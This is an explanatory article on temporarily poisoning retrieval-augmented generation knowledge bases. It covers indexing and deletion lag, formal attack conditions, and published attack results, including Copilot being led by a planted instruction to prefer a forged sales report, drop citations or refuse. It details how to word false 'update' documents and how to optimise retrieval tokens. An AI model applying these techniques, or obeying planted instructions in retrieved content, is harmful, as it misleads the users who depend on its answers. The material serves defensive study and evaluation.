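# Temporary poisoning of retrieval-augmented generation: planting false content in a knowledge base and deleting it afterwards

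## How does a RAG system use documents, and what happens when one is added or removed?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from passages that the system fetches from an outside collection when someone asks a question. Companies use it to let a chatbot answer from their own manuals, policies and support tickets, which the model never saw in training. They can change the answers by editing a document, without retraining the model, and so can anyone else who can write to the collection. In temporary poisoning, someone adds a document with false content, the system answers from it for a while, and the person then deletes it.

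Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a textbook, writes the design as a sum over the documents $d$ in a collection $\mathcal{D}$:

$$P(a \mid q, \mathcal{D}) = \sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}} P(a \mid q, d)\, P_{\text{ret}}(d \mid q, \mathcal{D})$$

Here $P_{\text{ret}}(d \mid q, \mathcal{D})$ is the chance that the search picks document $d$ for question $q$, and $P(a \mid q, d)$ is the chance that the model gives answer $a$ when given that document. Adding a document adds a term and takes some retrieval probability away from the others. Removing it drops the term, and the model's weights never change, so in theory deletion leaves no trace of the document. In a working system, $\mathcal{D}$ exists in more than one copy, which causes most of the problems with deletion.

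### From document to answer

Take a shop whose staff keep the refund policy on an internal wiki. The wiki is the source store, the place where the original documents live. A loader opens the page, extracts the text and keeps some metadata with it, such as the address, the section title and a timestamp. A splitter then cuts the text into chunks, passages that the system stores and retrieves as units. Roitman gives 512 tokens as a typical limit (a token is a word or a piece of one). Neighbouring chunks often overlap, so that a sentence at the boundary keeps its context. A document of $L$ tokens, cut into chunks of $W$ tokens with an overlap of $O$, yields

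$$N = \left\lceil \frac{L - O}{W - O} \right\rceil$$

chunks. A 1,200-token policy with $W = 512$ and $O = 64$ becomes three. A sentence in an overlap sits in two of them, so whoever removes the document has to remove every chunk cut from it.

An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The production models that Roitman compares produce embeddings of 768 to 4,096 numbers. A vector database stores each embedding with the chunk's text and metadata, and this searchable copy is the index. Because the index includes the text, the system can keep answering from a chunk after the original page is gone.

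When a customer asks a question, the same embedding model turns the question into a list of numbers $u = (u_1, \dots, u_n)$, and the system compares it with each chunk's embedding $v = (v_1, \dots, v_n)$ by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u_1 v_1 + \dots + u_n v_n}{\sqrt{u_1^2 + \dots + u_n^2}\;\sqrt{v_1^2 + \dots + v_n^2}}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths as vectors. Two lists that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. The system keeps only the $k$ chunks with the highest scores, called the top-k.

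A simple example, with embeddings of only two numbers, shows what adding one document does. Suppose the question "How long do I have to return an item?" has the embedding (3, 4), which has length 5. The index already holds three chunks, and someone plants a fourth.

| Chunk | Embedding | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted notice: returns within 90 days | (5, 12) | 63 / (5 × 13) | 0.97 |
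| Genuine policy: returns within 14 days | (4, 3) | 24 / (5 × 5) | 0.96 |
| Delivery times | (12, 5) | 56 / (5 × 13) | 0.86 |
| Staff parking | (4, −3) | 0 / (5 × 5) | 0.00 |

With $k = 2$, the model used to receive the genuine policy and the delivery times. Now it receives the planted notice and the genuine policy. Deleting the planted chunk restores the old top two. The score measures closeness of subject, not truth or date. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions score almost the same against the question, so a retriever without some signal of time cannot distinguish them.

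Larger systems often add keyword search or a second model that re-scores the candidates. One document may then have entries in several stores. The system in *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026), built for a scientific facility, writes each updated record to a vector store and a keyword store and also updates a knowledge graph.

The system assembles the prompt last. Roitman's standard template puts the retrieved chunks before the question, labels each with a number, source and page, and tells the model to answer only from this context and cite passages by number. The citation the customer sees therefore depends on metadata in the index and can point to a wiki page that no longer exists. Models can also attribute claims to documents that do not support them, which Roitman lists among the common failures of RAG.

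### The source store and the index are separate copies

Each change to the wiki has to be copied to the index. In Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service, this is done by an indexer, a crawler that extracts text from a data source. According to Microsoft, the indexer reads everything on its first run and can usually read only what has changed after that. Operators start it by hand or schedule it to run at most once every five minutes. Anyone who needs faster updates has to push each change to the source and the index at the same time. Indexers have no dedicated processing resources, so a run may also have to wait for other jobs.

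Amazon's equivalent changes only when a sync runs or an operator edits it directly. According to AWS's *Sync your data with your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base*, a sync skips unchanged documents, processes new and changed ones, and removes deleted ones from the vector store. With most vector stores, new text may take a few more minutes to become searchable. Operators can start syncs automatically. A developer's post on DEV Community describes a queue that collects file events, batches them and starts the sync job. With a custom data source, operators can also add or delete documents in the knowledge base directly, without a sync, as AWS's *Ingest changes directly into a knowledge base* explains.

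Indexing pipelines also differ in how they detect changes. The scientific facility's pipeline runs once a day and compares a content hash of each record, a short fingerprint of its text, with the state saved from earlier runs. Azure's storage indexers check when each file was last modified. According to Microsoft's *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage*, restoring a deleted file does not update its timestamp, so the indexer may skip it and leave a genuine document missing from the index.

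An edit normally reaches the index as a deletion followed by an insertion. In Roitman's recommended procedure, the system deletes every chunk with the document's identifier, splits the new text into chunks, embeds them, and inserts them. Adding a false sentence to an existing page and later reverting the edit therefore causes much the same sequence of insertions and deletions in the index as planting a whole document and deleting it.

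Deletions are harder to copy to the index than edits, because an indexer that looks for new timestamps finds nothing where a deleted file used to be. "Although change detection is a given, deletion detection isn't," Microsoft warns, and without further setup the deleted file's entries stay in the index. To prevent this, the operator first marks the file as deleted but leaves its data in place (a soft deletion). The indexer then finds the mark and removes the entry from the index, and the file itself is deleted last.

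This works only under certain conditions, which are easy to miss. The operator has to set the deletion policy before the first run. Files deleted before the policy was set stay in the index, and Microsoft advises building a new index in that case. With the storage service's own soft-delete feature, the indexer has to process the file while it is still soft-deleted, so the retention period must be well above the interval between runs. Neither variant works where one file becomes many index entries; there the operator must send the index a deletion request directly. Greentree, in *Document not deleted when Blob is removed using Indexers*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, reports what looks like a related failure. In her test installation, one indexer cut files into chunks and another indexed the chunks. A deleted file's entries disappeared from the first index but stayed in the final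 one. This is one user's account of one setup, though the setup came from the default workflow.

Once a change reaches the index, some parts can update slightly later than others, though this delay is negligible compared with the wait for a nightly update. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) measured a mean gap of 3.54 milliseconds between updates to a document's metadata and its vector when the two were stored in separate systems, and no gap when a single transaction updated both.

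*Lightfoot* (2026) gives an exact test for complete deletion. Let $G(D)$ be the store that the system builds from a set of documents $D$, and split $D$ into $A$ and $B$. Deleting $B$ from $G(A \cup B)$ should leave a store equal to $G(A)$, the one that would exist if $B$ had never been added. A plain list of chunks easily passes this test, at least for search results. *Lightfoot* concerns graph indexes, which store entities such as people and places along with the links between them, and deletion from these can easily fail the test. For example, if each entity keeps a list of its $k$ nearest neighbours and a deletion removes one, the next-nearest does not move up to replace it, so the links differ from those in $G(A)$.

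### Four moments

Four points in time describe any temporary poisoning:

- $t_1$: someone plants the document in the source store.
- $t_2$: its chunks become searchable in the index.
- $t_3$: someone deletes it from the source store.
- $t_4$: answers stop using it.

Exposure runs from $t_2$ to $t_4$. The deletion lag is the part of it from $t_3$ to $t_4$.

Suppose the shop's index synchronises every night at 02:00 and handles deletions properly. Someone posts a false notice on the wiki on Monday at 09:00 and deletes it on Tuesday at 17:00. The notice was on the wiki for 32 hours, but answers could draw on it from 02:00 on Tuesday to 02:00 on Wednesday, including nine hours after it was deleted. An investigator who matched customer complaints against the wiki's page history alone would get both the start and the end of that period wrong.

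If someone posts a notice and removes it on the same Monday, before the sync runs, it never reaches $t_2$ and may have no effect, although a queue that reacts to file events could still pick it up in between. If deletions do not propagate, $t_4$ does not come until someone removes the entries by hand or rebuilds the index. Even when a false refund notice is searchable for a day, it misleads nobody if no customer asks about refunds that day.

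### What counts as poisoning

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. Its entry *RAG Poisoning* (AML.T0070) covers adversaries who "inject malicious content into data indexed by a retrieval augmented generation (RAG) system", for instance by placing a manipulated document where the system will index it. The definition sets no minimum duration, so it still applies if the attacker deletes the document after a day.

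MITRE's catalogue has separate entries for two related attacks. In *Poison Training Data* (AML.T0020), the attacker alters the data that developers train a model on. This puts the vulnerability in the model itself, so deleting a file afterwards does not remove it. In *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* (AML.T0099), an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, retrieves the malicious content through one of those tools. If the tool reads the source live, the content does not need to be indexed first, so $t_1$ and $t_2$ coincide.

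The planted content can be a false claim or an instruction. A false claim takes the form of an ordinary document, like the 90-day notice in the shop's wiki. An instruction, or prompt injection, is text that directs the model to do something its user did not ask for. The RAG Poisoning entry also lists "false RAG entries", which MITRE's *False RAG Entry Injection* describes as text inside a regular entry that imitates a separate retrieved document. The imitation has no record of its own, so nobody can delete it directly.

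A planted instruction is easier to find than a planted false claim, because a command to a language model is out of place in a refund policy and a filter can look for it, while a false return period has the same form as a true one. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about defences: detecting prompt injections can reduce harm once a passage reaches the model, but it does not by itself prevent poisoning of the collection. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey, 42 describe attacks that begin with planted content in the collection, while only 4 of the 56 defence papers work mainly on the collection's integrity, its provenance (the record of where a text came from, who wrote it and when) or its repair. These counts cover published research and are little evidence of how often such attacks occur, but they show that defenders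 have fewer published methods for protecting and repairing the collection.

### Who can write to the collection

Xu and colleagues stress that an attacker does not need to tamper with the model or the user's prompt. Write access to something the system reads is enough, and many people have it, including employees. Azure's indexers, for example, can crawl file shares, databases and SharePoint, Microsoft's platform for shared documents, where ordinary staff create and edit pages as part of their jobs.

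Customers and other outsiders can also add text to a knowledge base if the company indexes what they send, such as emails to a support mailbox. MITRE's *Retrieval Content Crafting* notes that crafted text can stand alone in a document or an email and enter the database through normal ingestion, without a break-in. Anyone with a website could likewise supply text to a system that searches the web. Corrective RAG, one of the designs Roitman describes, falls back on a web search when the documents in its own collection look wrong or doubtful.

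Finally, the system itself can add entries. After each step, an agent with a memory may store what it observed, what it did and the result, and it searches these notes to answer later questions. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* describes attackers who exploit this by prompting a model to add instructions or preferences to its memory. Each chunk in a conventional index has a source, at least nominally. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, finds that the record of a note's source is lost when the system consolidates its stored material, so an outsider's claim can end up with the system as its only recorded author.

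## How can one planted document change the answer?

A document planted in the index changes an answer only if the search retrieves it for the question and the model then repeats its claim. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) states both as formal conditions, which help explain why many planted documents have no effect.

### Retrieval and adoption

Call the target question $q$, the planted text $p$, the false answer that the attacker wants $r$, and the genuine collection $\mathcal{D}$. The retrieval condition requires $p$ to be among the top-k chunks for the question:

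$$p \in \text{Top}_k(q,\ \mathcal{D} \cup \{p\})$$

If the system ranks chunks by similarity alone, a single planted text meets this condition when it scores higher than the $k$-th best genuine chunk. In the shop's index, with $k = 2$, the false notice only had to outrank the page on delivery times, not the genuine refund policy.

The generation condition concerns the model. Let $M(q, C)$ be the answer that the model gives to $q$ from a set of passages $C$. The condition is

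$$M(q, \{p\}) = r$$

so the model must give the false answer when the planted text is the only passage it has. Zou and colleagues reason that a text which works alone is also more likely to work next to others. That is plausible, but it is no guarantee. What the customer sees is the answer from the whole top-k, $M(q, \text{Top}_k(q, \mathcal{D} \cup \{p\}))$, and with one planted text the other $k-1$ passages are genuine. For the attack to succeed, the model has to adopt the false claim in spite of them:

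$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{adopted} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

Either factor can be close to zero while the other is close to one. Zou and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia. When they planted copies of the question itself, the copies filled the top five search results, but the system gave the false answer to only 3% of the questions. They also planted texts that a program had optimised to make a model produce the false answer, without trying to make the search find them. None of these reached the top five, but the false answer still appeared for 2% of the questions, presumably because the system sometimes made the same mistake unaided.

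The two conditions can also conflict. A text that only repeats the question has an embedding very similar to the question's but contains no claim, and adding a claim may make the embedding less similar. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote each planted text in two parts, one for each condition.

### Five planted texts per question

In the main experiments, the attacker knew each question and could add five texts for it, but could not read the collection or query the model or the retriever. The collections held 2.7 million passages for Natural Questions, 5.2 million for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, and 8.8 million for MS MARCO, which consists of web text. For 100 questions from each dataset, the system retrieved five passages per question and passed them to Google's PaLM 2. The model gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, respectively.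 With seven other models, including GPT-4, the rates were between 88% and 98%. An attacker who also knew the retriever's parameters did about as well.

We can learn little from these rates about how a model chooses between conflicting passages, because it rarely had to. When the attacker planted five texts and the system retrieved five passages, 96% of the retrieved passages on Natural Questions were the attacker's. The success rate rose as Zou and colleagues increased the number of planted texts among the five, and was very high once more than three were false. They also had the system retrieve 50 passages, about one in ten of them false, and the model gave the false answer to 41% of the HotpotQA questions. That is far below 99%, but it shows that a planted claim can prevail even when only a small minority of the passages contain it.

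More elaborate systems gave the false answer less often but did not prevent the attack. Corrective RAG, which grades retrieved documents before using them, still gave the false answer for 74% to 78% of the questions. An agent that searched in several steps did so for 52% to 72%.

The system retrieved a planted text for only 0.3% of 1,000 questions on other subjects, and none of its answers to them changed. Someone who checks a poisoned system with a few random questions will therefore most likely find nothing wrong.

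### From five texts to one

A single document suits temporary poisoning because the attacker needs only one write and one deletion. Changing the answer is harder with one document, though, because at least four of the five retrieved passages are genuine. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and introduces CorruptRAG, an attack whose text describes the true answer as outdated. AuthChain, from the 2025 paper *One Shot Dominance*, instead supports the false answer with a chain of invented evidence and an appeal to authority. Neither attack involves querying the target system while preparing the text.

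Two attacks from the autumn of 2026 present the false answer as an update. In the planted document, the attacker concedes that the old answer used to be correct and then gives a reason why it has changed. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *ToxicRAG* without access to the target system. They tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and report success rates of 86% to 91% on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS MARCO.

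Those figures come from very small indexes. For Natural Questions, the index held between 115 and 127 genuine passages, out of 2.7 million in the full collection, and 100 planted documents, one for each question, so nearly half of the index was false. On average, 47% of the top five results came from the planted set, including documents about other target questions, which left fewer genuine passages to counter the false claim. HotpotQA was similar, with 200 genuine passages. Only the MS MARCO index was larger, with 9,139, and there the search returned a planted document for just 66% of the questions.

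The numbers also vary between runs. In a separate test with the same model, retriever and $k$, the rate on Natural Questions was 71% instead of 88%. Lu and colleagues give no confidence intervals and warn against reading their results as measurements on the full collections. When they enlarged the HotpotQA index to as many as 100,000 passages, still under 2% of the full collection, their attack's success varied less than that of a CorruptRAG variant.

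Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, used the complete collections. Their attack, Monologue, also presents the falsehood as a correction to the record. The attacker may ask the target system six questions beforehand but sees only its answers. The attacker then revises the document offline, testing it against their own models, before planting it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also re-ran earlier attacks with one document each. For each collection, the table gives the percentage of 100 questions that Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, answered as the attacker wanted when given five retrieved passages.

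| Attack, one document per question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 34 | 33 | 14 |
| Planted instruction | 49 | 56 | 48 |
| AuthChain | 58 | 63 | 33 |
| CorruptRAG | 65 | 49 | 60 |
| Monologue | 82 | 82 | 40 |

With 100 questions in each cell, the margin of error is up to about ten percentage points. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG falls from 97% with five texts to 34% with one, but the model and the method of judging answers also changed. AuthChain reaches 58% here, compared with the 80% that Lu and colleagues measured using the same model and a small index. The two tests used different retrievers and judges, so index size may not explain the whole gap, but the larger index is a good reason to rely more on the lower figure.

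No attack in the table performs best on all three collections. Monologue is also weaker against some other models. On Natural Questions, it succeeded 74% of the time with Llama 3 70B, 58% with Gemma 4 12B and 52% with Phi-4 14B. AuthChain did better than Monologue with Gemma and Phi-4. Llama 3 70B is the largest model in this comparison, so the results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would respond.

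### What makes a model adopt the claim

Zhao and colleagues also measured the two factors separately. On Natural Questions, their search retrieved the Monologue document for 97% of the questions, and the model adopted the claim in 84.5% of those cases, which gives the 82% in the table. The search retrieved a bare statement of the false answer every time, partly because every planted document in these tests had the target question as its title. But the model adopted the false answer in only 55% of those cases.

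Planted documents succeeded more often when they explained why the old answer no longer held. Documents that acknowledged the true answer but gave no reason for the change succeeded 65% of the time, and those that gave a reason but did not mention the true answer succeeded 60% of the time. Documents that did both succeeded 82% of the time, probably because a model given two different answers can use the planted explanation to reconcile them. Documents that gave a reason but denied the true answer succeeded 73% of the time, and the difference from 82% could be due to chance ($p = 0.078$).

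The six preparatory questions may contribute little. Without them, Monologue succeeded 73%, 77% and 41% of the time on the three collections, and none of the differences from the full version was statistically significant. Skipping the questions also makes the attack harder to investigate, because an attacker who never queries the system beforehand leaves no suspicious questions in its logs.

When Monologue failed on MS MARCO, it was almost always because the model did not adopt the false answer. The search found the planted document for 99% of the questions, but the model gave the false answer to only 40%. The unpoisoned system was also most accurate on this collection, answering 87 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 66 and 68 on the other two. Clear genuine passages may have made the false claim less persuasive, but they are not reliable protection, since CorruptRAG succeeded on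 60% of the same questions. Zhao and colleagues suspect that CorruptRAG's more direct wording works better here because the questions consist largely of keywords.

All of these tests use public facts that a model may have learned in training. But a model won't have learned a shop's return period, so it depends entirely on the retrieved passages. It would probably adopt a false return period more readily than a false date from Wikipedia, though none of these tests used private documents of this kind.

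### How far the results carry to realistic collections

Most research on planted instructions assumes that the text is already in the model's context. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues tested whether a search would find it. They used 11 collections of between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, and planted one text for each of 100 questions per collection. The text told the model to answer "Yes" whatever the question was. When the text wasn't adapted to the question, it never reached the top five search results in any collection.

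Attackers usually try to get planted text retrieved by repeating the question in it. This black-box method, which needs no knowledge of the retriever, brought only modest gains. On ArguAna, a collection of arguments, the search found the text about 20% of the time. ArguAna is a hard case because its questions average 193 words and the comparison allowed at most 20 tokens of added text, so only a fraction of the question fit.

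Chang and colleagues then used a search algorithm to choose a few extra tokens that bring the text's embedding close to the question's. With five to ten such tokens, the text reached the top five for nearly every question in seven of the collections. On MS MARCO and ArguAna, it took around 15 tokens to reach the top five for more than 80% of questions. The attacker has to guess correctly which embedding model the target uses and be able to query it, up to 150,000 times for each text in the default setting. Tokens chosen with a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model.

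The attack's success depended on how close the genuine documents already were to the question, and the size of the collection made no visible difference. Chang and colleagues measure this closeness by the similarity score of the fifth-best genuine document. In NFCorpus, a medical collection, the score averaged about 0.64 and the optimised text always got into the retrieved results. On MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for the questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. A question that many pages answer is therefore harder to poison than one that a single page answers, even if the first question's collection is much smaller. Refund periods, opening hours and contact details typically appear on a single page.

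Unoptimised false documents can still change the answer when they are about the subject of the question. The planted text in this study was an instruction unrelated to the question, so a low similarity score was to be expected, whereas a false refund notice is about refunds. Zou and colleagues planted false passages on the right subject, again five per question, without adding anything to help the search. On Natural Questions, these made up 48% of the retrieved passages, and the system gave the false answer to 69% of the questions. The corresponding figures were 99% and 100% on HotpotQA, and 36% and 57% on MS MARCO. Chang and colleagues cite a 58% success rate on Natural Questions with Llama 2 7B for a single false document that repeats the question. They matched that rate with an optimised addition of two tokens. Retrieval is still a barrier for false claims about the subject of the question,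 but a much lower one than for unrelated instructions.

Their test on emails comes closest to an ordinary company's data. They took one user's mailbox from the Enron archive, a public collection of real corporate email, and planted one message for each of ten common questions. This time, repeating the question in the message was enough for the search to find it every time in three of the four attacks they tried on a single agent. But the models rarely followed the planted instruction to give a fixed answer. GPT-4o complied in 14% of cases and the smaller GPT-4o mini in none. Even when the researchers ensured that the instruction was in the model's input, GPT-4o complied in only 4%. These rates are for a command to ignore everything else, so they are weak evidence about how a model would treat a false statement in an ordinary email.

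Chang and colleagues did not test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or re-score the candidates with a second model. With keyword search alone, using the standard BM25 method, Monologue still succeeded 79% of the time on Natural Questions, 73% on HotpotQA and 53% on MS MARCO. None of these studies tested whether a combined system would reject more planted documents.

### What screening can and cannot find

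An operator could try to stop planted documents before they enter the index. One common proposal is to filter by perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the language model gives to each token after the ones before it. Random characters and awkward strings of words score high. Fluent prose scores low, whether or not it is true. Zou and colleagues found that a threshold strict enough to catch most of their planted texts also flagged a large share of the genuine ones. (They name a tokeniser, a program that only splits text into tokens, as the model behind these scores, so the exact figures deserve some caution.) The optimised tokens that Chang and colleagues add do raise perplexity,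 and a filter caught them at first, but an adapted version of the text scored lower than the genuine documents.

Another kind of screen compares documents with one another. An attacker who plants five texts giving the same false answer to one question creates a small group of unusually similar documents. The simplest version of this screen looks for exact duplicates. Zou and colleagues tried it, but it did not help because a language model had worded each planted text differently. A screen that compares embeddings could do better, since different wordings of the same claim still have similar embeddings.

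This approach has no group to find when the attacker plants only one document. The planted text may resemble the genuine refund policy, but so do last year's policy, the summary on the help page and every legitimate revision. A screen that flags any document resembling one other document will flag a large part of any normal wiki.

A scanner that reads each document by itself cannot distinguish a false notice from a true one with the same wording. Suppose an attacker plants the sentence "Customers may return items within 90 days" in one shop's knowledge base, where it is false, and the same sentence is true at another shop. The scanner must treat both notices the same way, so any rule that blocks the false one also blocks the true one.

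The operator can supply some of that information by checking new documents against old ones. Such a check would detect that one page allows 14 days and another allows 90. But a real change in the shop's policy would produce the same conflict, and the autumn 2026 attacks deliberately imitate such a change. The check can therefore flag the document for human review, but it can't determine which page is right.

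Other defences act later, when the system writes its answer. Zhao and colleagues tested three against Monologue:

| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 82 | 40 |
| InstructRAG: the model has to reason about the evidence it retrieved | 71 | 75 | 50 |
| Paraphrase: a model rewrites each passage first | 63 | 77 | 39 |
| Astute RAG: the model weighs the passages against its own knowledge | 30 | 46 | 21 |

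The first two help little, because the planted document includes a reason for its claim and keeps its meaning when reworded. Astute RAG cuts the attack's success rate by roughly half or more, but it relies on what the model learned in training, which doesn't help with a refund period that appears only in the shop's documents.

In a fourth test, the system answered from each passage separately and then combined the answers, so that a single false passage could not affect how it read the others. Monologue's success rate fell to 43%, 39% and 20%. Part of the remaining success may come from questions that the other passages don't answer, where the planted passage supplies the only answer. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how many correct answers the system loses by using this defence.

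They recommend that systems require several sources to agree before overturning an established fact, and that documents carry a cryptographic signature showing their origin. The first rule suits an encyclopedia better than a shop, which has only one page on refunds. Requiring a second independent source would block the false notice but also every genuine policy change, unless the system could also verify who was entitled to make the change.

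## How long does a deleted document go on shaping answers?

A planted document that gets past these defences keeps affecting answers until it is removed from the index. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) found that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's own files, went on using a planted document for about 42 seconds after its deletion. Other products have documented delays of hours, or weeks with some settings. A collection built from a scheduled snapshot can also contain a false passage that had already disappeared from the original site.

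### A forged sales report

The attacker in the study is an employee who can put files on the company's shared drive but cannot change Copilot or other people's prompts. RoyChowdhury and colleagues illustrate the attacks with an invented company, WeSellThneeds LLC, which sells fleece jackets in Whoville. Alice, the regional sales manager, reports that fourth-quarter revenue rose by 25% to 65% in three districts and that the company is expanding into a fourth. Bob, the executive sales director, makes his decisions from Copilot's summary of her report. Eve, a saleswoman in Alice's division, wants to sabotage the region. She writes a report with much lower revenue, turns every rise into a fall, and concludes that the company is closing its operations there. Both reports are in SharePoint, which Copilot searches for documents, and all three employees can open them.

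Eve's forged report failed at first. When Bob asked about jacket sales, Copilot presented both her report and Alice's, named who wrote each and linked to both files. Bob could see that the reports contradicted each other, and someone would soon have questioned Eve's. Copilot used her report instead of Alice's only after she added an instruction to prefer it. Other instructions made Copilot leave out its citations or refuse to answer questions on the subject. The autumn 2026 attacks described in the previous section need no such instruction.

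In the deletion attack, Eve posts the forged report, waits a while and deletes it. Bob then asks his question, and Copilot still answers that sales are falling and the region is closing. The answer links to the deleted file, so the link opens an error page. In the printed example, Copilot names Alice as the author, although the link had pointed to Eve's file. Bob may take the link as a sign that the claim has a source, but he can't open the file to see who wrote it.

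The printed conversations are better read as illustrations than as transcripts, because one combines Alice's revenue figures with Eve's percentages and the reports' titles change between lines. In the deletion example, the forged report contains no instruction, yet Copilot omits Alice's report, which it had previously shown alongside the forgery. RoyChowdhury and colleagues do not explain the difference, but they mention a test that combined the deletion with the overriding instruction, so the instruction may have played a part here too.

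In another variant, a colleague's new document repeats the false figures. Bob asks Copilot about sales while Eve's report is still in place, saves the answer in his own document and shares it. Eve then deletes her report. Copilot indexes Bob's document and uses it to answer the next colleague who asks. If that answer has a citation, it leads to Bob, who made an honest mistake. Even though the index is up to date, it contains the false figures until someone corrects Bob's document. RoyChowdhury and colleagues report that chaining attacks worked in a test, but they give no counts or durations, so it is unclear how often employees would pass the figures on. An assistant's memory or a cache can preserve a claim similarly.

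### Minutes to appear, seconds to disappear

To measure the timings, the team filled a SharePoint drive with documents generated from HotpotQA, a question set also used in the PoisonedRAG experiments. They asked Copilot the same question repeatedly and noted when the answer changed.

With 100 genuine documents on the topic and one planted document, the basic attack changed the answer after 74 seconds. With 500 genuine and 50 planted documents, it took 406 seconds. The delay grew with both numbers, which RoyChowdhury and colleagues attribute to the extra work of indexing and retrieval. When the attacker, Eve, could read only half of the 500 genuine documents, the delay rose to 587–615 seconds. The researchers don't explain this increase, and it is hard to see why Eve's reading rights would affect a search that Copilot runs for Bob. Attacks with the other instructions took 213 to 712 seconds,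 or 38 to 138 seconds when the overriding instruction had already taken effect.

Deletions took effect faster. The table shows how many seconds Copilot kept using the deleted content in its chat answers and when asked to write a new file.

| What the team removed | Chat answers | New files |
|---|---|---|
| False text, from a document that stayed in place | 74.4 ± 2.87 | 38.8 ± 3.87 |
| A whole planted document | 42.4 ± 2.06 | none |
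| Genuine text, from a document that stayed in place | 183.4 ± 4.84 | 143.2 ± 6.4 |
| A whole genuine document | 164.2 ± 3.25 | none |

Text edited out of a document therefore lasted longer than text in a deleted document, possibly because Copilot has to read and index an edited file again, whereas it only has to drop the existing entries for a deleted one. Once a whole document was deleted, Copilot no longer used it to produce new files. The false figures can therefore get into a document that Copilot writes for Bob only if he asks for it before Eve deletes hers. After that, he can still copy them from a chat answer, but only for about 42 seconds.

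The rows on genuine content come from a test of confidentiality. If a manager shares a salary list with the wrong people and then deletes the file, Copilot could still reveal its contents for 164.2 seconds, almost four times as long as it used a planted document. An index does not distinguish genuine documents from planted ones, so the gap must come from some other difference between the tests. Perhaps the genuine documents that remained on the topic replaced the planted one in the answer as soon as its ranking slipped, while a deleted genuine document had no such competitor. Conditions that the study does not describe changed the result almost fourfold, so the figure of 42.4 seconds is less exact than its margin of ±2.06 seconds suggests.

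### What the timings leave open

RoyChowdhury and colleagues attribute the lag to periodic indexing. Copilot searches an existing index, they argue, because checking every file for every question would be slow and expensive. But their own numbers fit a fixed timetable poorly. If Copilot refreshed its index every $P$ seconds and the team deleted files at random moments, the wait would be anywhere between 0 and $P$ seconds, with

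$$\text{mean} = \frac{P}{2}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{P}{\sqrt{12}}$$

If the system refreshes on a fixed schedule and files are deleted at random times, a mean delay of 42.4 seconds implies a refresh about every 85 seconds and a standard deviation of about 24 seconds, roughly twelve times the reported 2.06. A fixed schedule could still fit these figures if the team always deleted the file at the same point in the cycle, or if 2.06 is the standard error of about 140 trials. A simpler explanation is that the deletion itself triggers an update, which takes about 40 seconds. The difference matters for worst-case planning because some deletions would take up to twice the average on a fixed schedule, while an update triggered by the deletion would take about the same time whenever it happens.

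The main text doesn't give the number of trials, the pause between questions or the size of the collection in the deletion tests. It also leaves out whether each question started a new conversation. If the team stayed in one chat, Copilot's earlier answers would have remained in the model's context and could have led it to repeat the false claim even after the document was gone from the index. All the timings also come from repeating one question, and Copilot might have stopped retrieving the document earlier or later if the question had been worded differently.

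The largest test collection with a reported size held 550 documents on the topic. New documents took longer to appear in larger collections, so deletions may take longer there too, but the study doesn't test this. The *ConfusedPilot* team reports on its project page that it has also seen the problem in RAG systems with Llama, Vicuna and OpenAI models, but gives no deletion times for them. All the measured times therefore come from a single product in 2024.

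### What ten minutes of exposure amounts to

The measured times can still show how much the deletion lag adds to an attack. Suppose Eve's report stays on the drive for ten minutes, becomes searchable after 74 seconds and affects answers for 42.4 seconds after its deletion. In terms of the four moments from the opening section, the exposure $E$ is

$$E = (t_3 - t_1) - (t_2 - t_1) + (t_4 - t_3) = 600 - 74 + 42.4 = 568.4 \text{ seconds}$$

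If employees ask six relevant questions an hour, the expected number of affected answers is

$$\mu = 6 \times \frac{568.4}{3600} \approx 0.95$$

and if the questions arrive independently of one another at a constant rate, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - e^{-\mu} \approx 0.61$$

This assumes that the attack works every time somebody asks. If it works 82% of the time, the best rate for a single document in the previous section's comparison, the expected number of affected answers falls to 0.78 and the chance of at least one falls to 54%. Questions also come in clusters, for instance on the morning before a sales meeting, so the attack could affect several answers or none in the same ten minutes.

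The lag after deletion accounts for 42.4 of the 568.4 seconds of exposure, or 7%. If Copilot had dropped the report the moment Eve deleted it, the chance of at least one affected answer would still have been 58%. How long a new document takes to appear matters more. If it takes 406 seconds, as it did in the largest collection, the exposure shrinks to 236.4 seconds and the chance falls to 33%.

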